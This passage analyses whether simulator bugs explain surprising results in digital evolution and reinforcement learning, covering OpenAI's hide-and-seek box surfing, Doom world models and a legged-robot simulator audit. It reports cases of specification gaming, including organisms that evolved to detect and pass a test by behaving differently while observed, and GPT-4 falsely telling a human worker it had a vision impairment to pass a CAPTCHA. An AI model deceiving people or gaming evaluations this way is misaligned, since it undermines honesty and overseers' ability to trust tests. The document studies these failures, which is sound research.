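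Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that never moved. To fix this, Krcah instead scored how high a creature raised the block that had started out lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold. The new winners had a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. Both exploits came from the way jumping was scored, not from a fault in the simulated physics.

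William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of atoms. The score was each arrangement's energy, calculated with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom on the same point, which the model rated as very low in energy, although real atoms repel each other strongly at close range. The table counts this as an engine error because the model simulated the physics incorrectly. Lehman and colleagues file it under misspecified fitness functions, which is understandable because the energy was also the fitness function.

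After the physicists patched their model, the search produced more solutions with excellent scores, but these broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. NERO is the easiest case to classify because the wall-walking stopped once the developers repaired the game engine, and few of the other cases have evidence as clear.

In the two cases with disabled arms, the strategy was surprising because it overcame a fault. In one experiment, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to sweep the arm into the box at the right angle and speed to force the fingers apart and wedge the box between them. The account by Lehman and colleagues doesn't mention a trial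 on a physical arm. If the simulated fingers gave way more easily than real ones would, the strategy exploited an engine error.

The other arm, OSCAR-6, had to reach a target in mid-air. After the researchers changed the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before, because a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. On a joint without friction, the slow and fast halves of the movement would cancel out, so the trick presumably relied on friction to hold the base still during the slow half. The bug made the task harder, but the mechanics of the solution seem sound, since real joints also have friction.

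The humanoid that slid on its hips comes from a 2024 paper by Sumeet Batra's team. In the usual walking benchmark, the simulator ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves time and makes learning easier. Batra's team removed this rule to see what would happen. They were sorting gaits by foot contact, as in the project with the six-legged robot, and had assumed that a gait without foot contact was impossible. The robot immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor.

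Dharna and colleagues place this under environmental weaknesses and, in a linking passage, describe it as an agent exploiting bugs in a physics engine. Their account of the experiment mentions no bug, only a rule that the researchers had deliberately removed. The table counts the result as a valid solution. The two papers also disagree about a very similar result, the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. The first lists it among "legitimate solutions", and the second calls it an exploit.

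In two other cases, Dharna and colleagues choose the group by how the researchers fixed the problem. They say they could have listed the hide-and-seek agents that ran away forever under reward exploits, but chose environmental weaknesses because the fix changed both the reward and the environment. They would have moved the StarCraft units that left the field to reward exploits if the researchers had penalised leaving. But the units would have behaved the same way whichever fix the researchers later chose, so a fix isn't a reliable guide to the cause. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the groups "necessarily fuzzy".

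### If the doubtful cases go the other way

At least ten entries outside the first two rows of the main table could arguably belong there.

| Entry | Classified as | Why it might be a simulator fault |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled robot arms | Valid solution | The simulated fingers may have given way too easily |
| Humanoid on its hips | Valid solution | The simulated floor may have been too slippery |
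| Phantom items in Minecraft | Misspecified objective | A glitch let items appear in the inventory that the agent had not made |
| Networks that learned the order of their food | Misspecified objective | Food and poison always alternated, so the networks didn't need to look |
| Organisms that played dead | Misspecified objective | Unchanging inputs let them recognise the test |
| Mislabelled puzzles | Misspecified objective | The model writing the puzzles could add comments that misled the judge |
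| Strained reactor coils | Misspecified objective | The controller could use coils intended for another purpose |
| GPT-4 and a CAPTCHA | Valid solution | The model could reach a human worker online |
| Parasites in Tierra | None of these | Programs could run code belonging to their neighbours |
| Doubled genomes | None of these | With an odd number of instructions and an extra copy command, the copying loop missed the end of the genome |

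Some of these cases are harder to classify than others. In the experiment with the organisms that played dead, Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so his system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test looked like normal life. In response, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time, so many still passed. Varying the inputs reduced the problem but didn't end it, so the weakness lay mainly in the filter.

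The CAPTCHA case shows that a solution can be valid but unwelcome. Researchers testing GPT-4 had suggested that it hire a human worker to solve an image puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied falsely that it had a vision impairment. The researchers hadn't suggested the lie, but GPT-4 completed the task by a method they had allowed.

If the arms, the humanoid and the Minecraft items are all engine errors, the engine total rises from 7 to 10, or 17% of the 58 entries. Counting the other seven as interface flaws brings the combined total of engine errors and interface flaws to 23, or 40%. Also excluding the remaining valid solutions and unclassifiable cases gives 23 out of 37, or 62%. So the weak form holds for these collections only if interface flaws count as simulator bugs, valid solutions don't count as surprises and several of the doubtful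 cases are classified in its favor. On the strict definition, in which only engine errors are simulator bugs, the weak form fails under all of these classifications.

The strict count may also be too high. It includes Q*bert, which is a finished arcade game rather than a simulation of something else, so its bugs are part of the real system. Without Q*bert, the count would be six.

### How people choose which stories to tell

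The falling towers would have beaten Sims's original score even in a perfect simulator, so at least some surprises don't depend on faulty physics. Even a biased sample can show this, and it counts against the strong claim that simulator bugs explain every surprise. The proportions in the sample are less reliable, because they depend on which cases reached the collectors.

Both calls for anecdotes favoured good stories. The call for the 2026 collection invited reports of surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave reward hacking and loopholes as examples. The organisers also approached researchers who had told them stories over drinks at conferences. This favours misspecified objectives and interface flaws over engine errors. Hardly anyone would bother to submit a simulation that blows up and scatters body parts, like those that Taylor and Massey's filters caught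 automatically.

Such bugs rarely reach the published literature either. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why surprises in general go unpublished. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report. The surprising behaviour is often unrelated to the research question or hinders work on it. Papers also conventionally describe only the final, successful experiments.

Nobody has measured how often researchers report each kind of failure, and a difference in these rates could change the count a lot. The two collections have 17 entries for misspecified objectives and 7 for engine errors. If researchers were five times as likely to report a misspecified objective as an engine error, correcting for this would reduce the 17 to 3.4, making engine errors about twice as common as misspecified objectives. If researchers instead preferred to report engine errors, perhaps because a creature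 shooting into the air makes a better video, engine errors would be even rarer than the table suggests.

The collections also don't include the total number of experiments from which the anecdotes were drawn. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but 90 submissions could have come from 200 experiments or 200,000.

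They propose a survey asking practitioners how often they experience surprise. Because the answers would still be self-reports, they also consider recording researchers' physiological signals while they work and comparing these with what the researchers say. They expect this to be expensive. Their 2026 sequel collected more stories instead of running the survey. A survey of how often surprises happen wouldn't show what causes them. A better method would be to have a random sample of research groups write down what they expect before each experiment, then log every departure from it, including the boring ones, and any cause they find.

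Benchmarks for language models do have a denominator, because they run models on a fixed set of tasks and can report how often the models cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites two, the Reward Hacking Benchmark and EvilGenie. But testers who look for exploits won't be very surprised to find them, so the benchmarks' exploit counts don't measure how often models surprise people.

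## The hide-and-seek experiment, strategy by strategy

For most of the anecdotes, the only evidence of what the researchers expected is their memory. OpenAI's hide-and-seek game is better documented. Bowen Baker and six colleagues reported how many games the agents played before each new strategy appeared, and which strategy they had expected to be the last. These details make it possible to examine whether each strategy was a surprise and what caused it.

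### The game

The game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* runs in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each side has one to three agents. The agents can move the arena's boxes and ramps but not its randomly generated rooms and walls. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers are frozen for the first 96 (40%), so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects.

After that, hiders earn +1 on each step if no seeker can see any of them, and −1 if a seeker can see at least one. Seekers earn the opposite. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp. An agent that leaves an 18-metre square receives a penalty of 10.

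The agents can only move horizontally in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. The simulator moves an agent by applying a horizontal force to its body, which has no legs or wheels and can't jump.

The agents learned by self-play over nearly 500 million games. About 4,000 games ran in parallel and the run took five days, according to Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*. That works out at roughly three and a half seconds per game.

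### Six stages, four of them expected

| Stage | Games played so far | What the agents do | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Valid solution |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Valid solution |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and go over the wall | Valid solution |
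| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | Valid solution |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | Interface flaw |
| Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock every box before they build | Valid response to an interface flaw |

The first four stages did not surprise the team, according to Quanta Magazine. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. They described the two later stages as surprises, and Baker told Benson that box surfing was probably the biggest.

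The agents played about 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing without reaching a new stage, more than twice as many as they had needed for all their earlier progress. If the team had stopped at 300 million games, they would have reported four strategies, all of which they had foreseen, even though the flaw behind box surfing was in the game from the start.

### How a seeker rides a box

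When a person walks, their feet push back on the floor and the floor pushes them forward. The simulator applies a forward force F directly to the agent, without modeling feet, and leaves out the backward push on the floor. This omission makes no difference because the floor can't move.

Grabbing is simplified too. When an agent grabs a box, the game welds the two together, so the box keeps the same position and angle relative to the agent until the agent lets go.

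Both simplifications are reasonable for an agent that stands on the floor and drags a box. But the movement action works whether or not the agent is on the ground, and an agent can grab a box that it is standing on. A seeker on top of a box can therefore push itself forward and take the box with it. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, and the friction between box and floor is f, then both accelerate at

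a = (F − f) / (m + M)

as long as F is greater than f.

A real rider would have nothing to push against except the box. The forward force F on the rider would come with an equal backward force on the box, and since the rider is holding on to the box, the two would cancel:

a = (F − F) / (m + M) = 0

A real rider couldn't glide across the room on the box, but might manage to jerk it along a little at a time, much as the disabled robot arm OSCAR-6 swung its own base around.

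The missing backward push matters only when an agent stands on something movable. That rarely happens before the seekers learn to climb, and the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so the game looked fine in its early stages. The same rule may have helped a little with ramp use, since a seeker coming off the top of a ramp could keep pushing itself forward in the air. The seeker could probably have cleared the wall on momentum alone, so ramp use still counts as a valid solution.

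### A physics bug or a design flaw?

Baker and colleagues trace box surfing to the movement action. In their closing discussion, they list it among exploits of small inaccuracies in the design of the environment, separately from inaccuracies of the physics simulation. Dharna and colleagues call it "a bug in the physics simulator", but they quote OpenAI's own explanation as evidence, which is that the agents' "actuation mechanism" lets them push themselves when they are off the ground. They add "in MuJoCo" to the quotation in square brackets, which makes the mechanism sound like part of the engine.

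The original description fits better. People who use MuJoCo decide what forces an agent can exert, and OpenAI chose a force that doesn't depend on touching the floor. MuJoCo then correctly computed what that force does to two bodies welded together. OpenAI also added the grab action. The guide that comes with OpenAI's *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes grabbing and locking as game mechanics, which programmers add in a separate layer from the modules that modify the simulator.

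Dharna and colleagues present the case as one of weaknesses in the simulator's "physics setup and implementation", and this flaw does lie in the setup. They also have reason to think that the agents exploited MuJoCo itself, because the hiders did so with the ramps. But the jumping creatures that Lehman and colleagues describe are a much clearer example of a simulator bug, because the force that lifted them came from an error in the collision code and not from a rule that a designer had written.

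Box surfing is a bug because the designers didn't intend it, not because it is physically impossible. Locking is about as unrealistic, since an agent with no tools can fix a box in place so firmly that the other team can't move it. Nobody calls locking a bug, because the designers put it in on purpose.

Box surfing comes from the movement rule, so a perfect physics engine would still reproduce it. A shorter time step or a better contact solver might remove an engine error, but neither would fix this. To stop it, the designers would have to change the game, for example by applying the force only when an agent is touching the floor, or by adding the missing backward push to whatever the agent is standing on.

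The label also affects what to expect outside the simulator. Whether box surfing would pass a transfer test depends on the kind of robot. A wheeled robot that tried to surf would go nowhere, but a drone could land on a box, grip it and drag it along because its propellers push against the air. Box surfing, the most famous example of the agents' unexpected behaviour, depends on breaking a real-world rule, although Quanta Magazine presented that behaviour as evidence of discovery "in a setting with real-world rules".

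### Running away with a screen

OpenAI's announcement of the experiment lists four surprising behaviours, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeated the list. One is box surfing, and another is endless running, in which hiders pick up a box and run away with it forever.

OpenAI's account of the running differs from that of Dharna and colleagues. OpenAI says it happened "in rare cases" when the team had set no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that early versions of the arena had no edge. In their account, the hiders, who had a head start, grabbed a movable wall, held it between themselves and the seekers and ran backwards, so they always won. The two accounts may describe different versions of the game.

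Either way, MuJoCo computed the motion correctly. The fault was in the boundaries of the world, so endless running is an interface flaw. People on an endless plain could try the same thing if they could run fast enough while carrying a screen.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the team responded by walling in the arena and adding the penalty in case the agents got past the walls. This stopped the running, but the new walls then played a part in the next exploit.

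### Pushing ramps through the wall

Some hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that they went through the outer wall to where the seekers couldn't reach them. OpenAI says that the hiders "abuse contact physics", and Benson calls it a glitch. This is an engine error, because the simulator was supposed to keep solid objects apart. Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls.

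The likely mechanism is a variant of the contact errors in soft robots, since MuJoCo also lets objects overlap a little. In a corner, the ramp presses against two walls at once while the hider keeps pushing. If the ramp sinks far enough into one wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side, in which case the engine pushes the ramp out of the arena. Thicker walls or a shorter time step should make this harder.

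With the fault fixed, the hiders could still have defended themselves by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena, as they do in stage four. Both strategies keep the ramps away from the seekers. The team had foreseen the locking, but the use of the engine error was a surprise.

### Launching from a ramp

In the last item on OpenAI's list, as Packt Hub repeats it, the seekers found that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp if they chose "the right angle". Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* misquotes this as "a right angle", which would mean running straight at the wall. The original wording means only that some angles work and others don't.

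OpenAI blames contact physics for the ramps that went through the wall, but doesn't give that explanation for launching. Dharna and colleagues don't mention launching. Launching could be an engine error or ordinary mechanics.

A ramp turns some of a seeker's forward motion into upward motion. Suppose a seeker reaches the top of a 30° ramp at 4 m/s. Its upward speed is 4 × sin 30° = 2 m/s, which carries it another 20 cm up before it starts to fall. A faster seeker or a steeper ramp would produce a higher leap without any fault in the physics engine.

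Alternatively, the seeker may drive itself into the narrow gap between ramp and wall, overlap with both, and shoot out when the engine separates them. This would resemble the robots that bounced off the simulated floor with more energy than they had when they hit it. A dependence on exactly the right angle is consistent with both explanations, because the ramp would also have to point the right way under the first.

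Measuring the energy could settle the matter. A seeker that arrives at speed v and goes on pushing with force F over a distance d can rise by at most

h = v²/(2g) + F·d/(m·g)

where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This assumes that the ramp is at rest and nobody else is pushing. At 4 m/s the first term is about 0.8 m. A seeker that rose higher than the limit would have gained energy from the engine. One could also replay the launch with a shorter time step and see whether the height changed. Until someone makes such a check, the cause of launching remains unknown.

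### What survives a change of environment

Baker's team also trained agents in simpler versions of the game. When they reduced the random variation between games, the agents went through all six stages in some settings but stopped after four or two in others. In a version with a simpler layout, called "quadrant", they reached four.

So the stages that the designers had foreseen were more robust than the ones that surprised them. This gives little support to the simulator-bug explanation, even though box surfing is the stage that depends on a flaw, because reducing the variety of the games doesn't repair the flaw. As far as the published descriptions go, agents in the simpler versions could still push themselves in mid-air but never learned to use this ability. In the two-stage settings, they didn't learn to use ramps either.

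Batch size, the amount of experience the agents learn from in each update, mattered in a similar way. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games the team allowed. A small training run can therefore make both the simulator and the agents look better behaved than they are.

The kind of search mattered too. OpenAI trained other agents in the same world without an opponent and rewarded them for reaching states they had rarely visited, an approach related to novelty search. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and their behavior became less interesting as the description of the world became more detailed. The engine was the same, so its faults alone weren't enough to produce anything like the hide-and-seek strategies. But OpenAI judged this by watching the agents, so it could have mistaken an exploit less obvious than a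 seeker gliding over a fort on a box for aimless movement.

The agents' skills carried over only weakly to other tasks in the same simulator. OpenAI tested them on jobs such as building a shelter or arranging boxes to match a blueprint. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did better on many of these than agents trained from scratch, but they didn't learn dramatically faster or score much higher. OpenAI attributes this to the agents having learned to build forts in a way that depended on the game. If so, we shouldn't expect a strategy as specialised as box surfing to appear unchanged in a different world.

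### Rebuilding the game

The most useful replication would change only the force in mid-air and train for at least as long as the original. A shorter run would prove little, because the original agents needed 380 million games to start surfing. OpenAI has published the code that builds the game, along with some trained agents, but it no longer updates the code. In May 2024, a user asked on the issues page for OpenAI's *multi-agent-emergence-environments* whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training.

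*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) describes a re-implementation in which agents can move freely in three dimensions, somewhat like drones. The hiders learn with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used, and the seekers with MA-POCA, an algorithm designed for teams. The project also uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of training conditions, and tests whether rewards tailored to the goal make strategies emerge sooner.

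Agents in this version can fly, so they are meant to be able to push themselves along in mid-air. Box surfing depends on that ability, and this version makes it an intended part of the game instead of removing it. The version also changes the learning algorithm, the rewards and the order of training, so if its agents surfed, or failed to, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. A rebuilt game can show that forts and ramps aren't peculiar to MuJoCo, but it doesn't test whether fixing the original game would stop box surfing.

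### Which version of the explanation fits

Of the four surprises on OpenAI's list, one is an engine error (removing ramps), two are interface flaws (box surfing and endless running) and one is undecided (launching). Engine errors therefore explain at most two. Even the weak form of the simulator-bug explanation needs a majority, so the case doesn't support it on the strict definition, which counts only engine errors. If interface flaws also count as simulator bugs, the case does support the weak form, because bugs then explain three or four of the surprises.

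The main training run also seems to be good evidence for the strong form in this broader sense. If agents couldn't apply force in mid-air, seekers couldn't surf and hiders wouldn't need to stop them, which would leave the four stages the team had expected. But this assumes that nothing else would have replaced box surfing, and the team had already been wrong once about where the stages would end. After all six appeared, they wrote that the game as it stood would probably not produce any more. They may be right this time, but that forecast is about the game with its flaw, and a repaired version might develop differently.

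One of their variants of the game gives a reason to doubt the strong form. In it, the hiders trapped the seekers during the preparation phase, when the rules let hiders rearrange the arena while seekers can't move. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising" and don't attribute it to the engine. Trapping the seekers is an effective way to avoid being seen, so it looks like a valid solution. If it is, a more accurate simulator would not have prevented it.

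## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the simulator

If simulator bugs explain the surprising strategies, searches in a more accurate simulator should find fewer of them. The simplest evidence comes from people who found a bug, fixed it and continued the search.

| Search | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's virtual creatures | Sims changed the integration method and patched the collision code | Other interesting gaits that obeyed the simulated physics |
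| NERO | The developers fixed the bug behind the wall-walking | The robots went round the walls, as everyone had expected |
| Carbon atoms | The physicists patched the model that let atoms share a point | High-scoring arrangements that broke a different physical law |
| Hide-and-seek | OpenAI walled in the arena and penalised leaving it | Some hiders pushed the ramps through the walls |

The original exploit stopped in all four cases, but only NERO's later results clearly matched what the strong form of the simulator-bug explanation predicts. The carbon search and the hide-and-seek game don't refute the strong form, because their repaired simulators still contained engine errors, which the search found next.

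Cases like these can't show how often fixing a simulator stops surprising strategies from appearing. People probably report fewer of the fixes that lead to ordinary behaviour, because those are less interesting. The search also continues after a fix, and a longer search may find new strategies even without one, as when the hide-and-seek agents began box surfing.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would run the faulty and the repaired simulator many times each, for the same length of time, and compare the results with predictions written down beforehand. None of the experiments below does this. They come from robotics and machine learning, where researchers vary the simulator because they want their controllers to work outside it.

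### Noise as a treatment

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to a simulator helps controllers transfer to a real robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors, and built a simulation of it from careful measurements. They then evolved neural networks for two tasks: exploring a small arena without hitting its walls or four cardboard cylinders, and driving towards a desk lamp.

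For each task, Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with as much noise as they had measured on the real Khepera robot, and five times with double that amount. They loaded the evolved networks onto the robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match depended on the noise level and was very good when the noise was realistic. The behaviours resembled each other at least somewhat at every level, though the researchers point out that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

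The statistical model of selection suggests why noise can help. In the example of the walking robots, halving the typical size of the simulator's errors made them a much smaller part of the winner's lead. Noise can have the same effect if the simulator varies its doubtful features at random and each robot's score is its average over four trials. If the errors in the four trials are independent, the standard deviation of their average is half that of a single trial's error (1/√4). Each trial is no more accurate than before, but a robot can no longer win by exploiting one particular mistake.

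Averaging over trials does not correct an error that every trial shares. If the simulator never models the stretching of a cable, varying the friction at random won't add that effect.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) divides a simulation into the base set, which contains the interactions the designer has chosen to model, and everything else the program needs to run. The second part has no counterpart in reality, so a controller that relies on it will probably fail on a real robot. Jakobi proposed adding so much noise to this part that no controller could score reliably by depending on it. He argued that if the controllers can also tolerate small errors in the base set, it doesn't matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is.

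He tested this with crude simulations built on look-up tables. One produced controllers for a simple memory task on the Khepera, and another produced controllers that steered a camera-carrying robot, hung from a gantry, towards a triangle rather than a square under very noisy conditions. In both experiments, the controllers that scored reliably in simulation worked very robustly in reality.

These results distinguish how inaccurate a simulator is from how much a search can gain from the inaccuracy, which the simulator-bug explanation tends to conflate. But they are not evidence about surprise. Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot did its task, whether or not it did so in the same way as in the simulation, so a controller with an entirely unexpected method would have passed.

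In a paper for the first European Conference on Evolutionary Robotics, Seth evolved a simulated Khepera robot to find its way home, and found that high noise promoted relatively complex behaviour and could even speed up evolution. This hints that noise doesn't make evolution duller, but complex behaviour isn't necessarily surprising, and the work stayed in simulation.

Domain randomisation is the modern descendant of these methods. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes it as randomising the configuration of a simulation to make the learned policy more robust. In 2018, OpenAI used it to train a simulated robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another, varying the friction, masses, motor strengths and other properties of the simulation. On the physical hand, the resulting policy reached a median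 of 13 targets in a row, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without randomisation.

Researchers disagree on how widely roboticists still use the method. Lin and Sun call it common. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, say that too much of it makes policies overcautious, and that it has fallen out of use as roboticists measure each robot's friction, inertia and delays more rigorously instead. They write mainly about large humanoids, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the field.

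### Fireballs that never form

Learned simulators offer a clearer test than hand-written ones because researchers can change their training data, size or randomness and measure their errors against the system they imitate.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, built a simulator of a scenario in the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

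Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. Another learned to predict the next list, and whether the player would die, from the player's action and what had happened so far. Together, the two networks formed a playable imitation of the game. They then evolved a very small controller entirely inside the imitation and tested whether it transferred to the real game.

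In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The learned game was only approximate (it couldn't keep the number of monsters right), and the controller had led it into situations unlike those in the recordings.

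This was an engine error, but an interface flaw made it easier to exploit. The controller received the predicting network's internal state as part of its input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To fix this, they made the learned game more random. The network assigns probabilities to possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how the program picks among them. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as learned. Higher temperatures give unlikely outcomes more weight, and lower ones give them less. The table shows the average survival time and its standard deviation.

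| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost the maximum in the learned game and slightly worse than a random player in the real one. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, because the program never picked the less likely outcome, in which a fireball appears. Any controller would have survived, so evolution had nothing to select for. The low scores in the real game therefore come at least partly from a broken simulator in which the controller could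 learn nothing, rather than from an exploit.

The best score in the real game came at a temperature of 1.15, where the learned game was noisier than the network's own best estimate of Doom. Raising the temperature above 1 doesn't make the imitation more faithful, so the table is better evidence that noise helps than that accuracy does.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, show theoretically that an imperfect simulator can still produce the best policy if the best action in the simulator is also best in reality in every situation. For example, doubling the length of every corridor in a simulated maze makes all the distances wrong but doesn't change the shortest route. Conversely, a simulator trained to predict well may be accurate mainly about features that don't matter for any decision, and Anand and colleagues argue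 that this can happen even with plenty of good data.

### A robot that couldn't imagine falling

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. It examines a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the simulator's network takes the robot's recent movements and joint commands and predicts the body's next state as 45 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. To train a walking policy, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, simulating two seconds of movement at a time.

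Singh rebuilt the network and trained new copies on the 200-second recording its developers had released, of trotting on flat ground. The copies quite accurately predicted the parts of the recording that Singh had held back from training. Singh then trained walking policies inside three of the copies and tested the policies in a conventional physics simulation, built by hand in MuJoCo, rather than on a real robot. The developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that simulation, so the physics model was at least good enough for a robot to walk in.

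Inside the learned simulators, the policies fell in at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%). In the physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator earned a lower imagined reward (2.1, compared with 3.8 to 5.1) but fell in only 10% of its episodes.

Accuracy on the recording didn't prevent this because the recording contained no falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts the end of an episode was never trained on one. Even when Singh gave it the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, it predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

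The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. This was partly because the training program used many speeds and turning rates, only about 13% of which were close to any in the recording. Testing the simulator on held-back parts of the same recording measures its errors on a competent trot, but not its errors when a leg moves to an unusual position.

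Accuracy also depends on how far ahead a network predicts. When Singh deleted 30% of the connections in some of the networks, those networks kept 90% of their predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% at 100 steps, because each error fed into the next prediction.

Singh also tried training on more data, but this didn't solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics simulation, including falls and random flailing, and trained new learned simulators on them. One predicted the physics better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it, compared with none in the released simulator. Singh later found design mistakes in these new simulators, including too little training, so they aren't a fair test of what more data can do.

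Another experiment started from the released simulator, which did produce walking policies, and trained 18 copies of it a little further on the physics data. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps, but 13 of them stopped producing policies that walked. Only two became more accurate at 100 steps, so lower accuracy at that length could explain the failures. Singh tested whether accuracy at 100 steps predicted walking, but the results were inconclusive. All 18 copies were also variants of a single simulator for one robot with one gait.

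A more promising check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator and see how well it did. This ranked the released simulator and its 18 copies much better than their short-range errors did. But it may only measure how much a copy differs from the simulator that the policy came from, and a team building its first simulator won't have such a policy.

### Training the simulator against its exploiters

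In May 2026, Dann and colleagues proposed to build the search for errors into the simulator's training. They judge a simulator by the policy it misjudges most. If V_real(π) is the total reward that a policy π would earn in the real environment, on average and with later rewards counting for less, and V_sim(π) is what it would earn in the simulator, the aim is to choose the simulator that minimises

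the largest value, over all policies π, of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|

Finding the worst policy directly is impractical, so they replace the problem with a more familiar one. Imagine an agent that acts in the real environment and receives a reward whenever the simulator mispredicts what happens next. The larger the misprediction, the larger the reward. They prove that

largest gap ≤ γ × L × E

where E is the most error such an agent could collect, γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay, and L limits how much a policy's predicted reward can change when the state changes slightly. With γ = 0.9, L = 3 points per metre and E = 0.5 m, for example, the simulator can't misjudge any policy by more than 1.35 points.

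The practical method alternates between collecting data where the simulator seems to be wrong, using an error-seeking policy, and training the simulator on those data. In one example, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blew. Random exploration rarely reached the gap, so the first simulator mispredicted the wind there. The error-seeking policy went straight to that area, and after further training the simulator predicted the wind correctly.

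On five simulated control tasks, the method cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 in regions where the dynamics change sharply, such as at contact with the ground. For a swinging pendulum, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error over all states, the usual measure of accuracy, rose from 0.055 to 0.076. A search would have found less to exploit in this simulator despite its higher average error.

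Dann and colleagues also trained policies only in the learned simulators for four tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. With their method, the policies did almost as well as possible in the target environment on all four tasks, but policies trained in simulators learned the ordinary way, on data from a reward-seeking policy, failed on three. The target environments were themselves simulations, so the policies moved from a learned simulator to a hand-written one.

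For ANYmal, an error-seeking policy might have supplied the data on falls that the recording lacked, since it would be rewarded for falling over if the simulator couldn't predict falls. Letting a real robot fall would be expensive. The guarantee also depends on the most error that any agent could collect, but an actual error-seeking policy may miss a rare fault that a larger search finds later.

### When accuracy gets in the way

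Morgenstein and colleagues argue that requiring an accurate simulator can stop a policy from learning. Reinforcement learning usually begins with random movements. In a small legged robot, random joint commands produce a rapid stutter of the feet, which soon turns into steps. A large humanoid needs much stiffer joint control to hold itself up, so the same random commands require more torque than its motors can supply.

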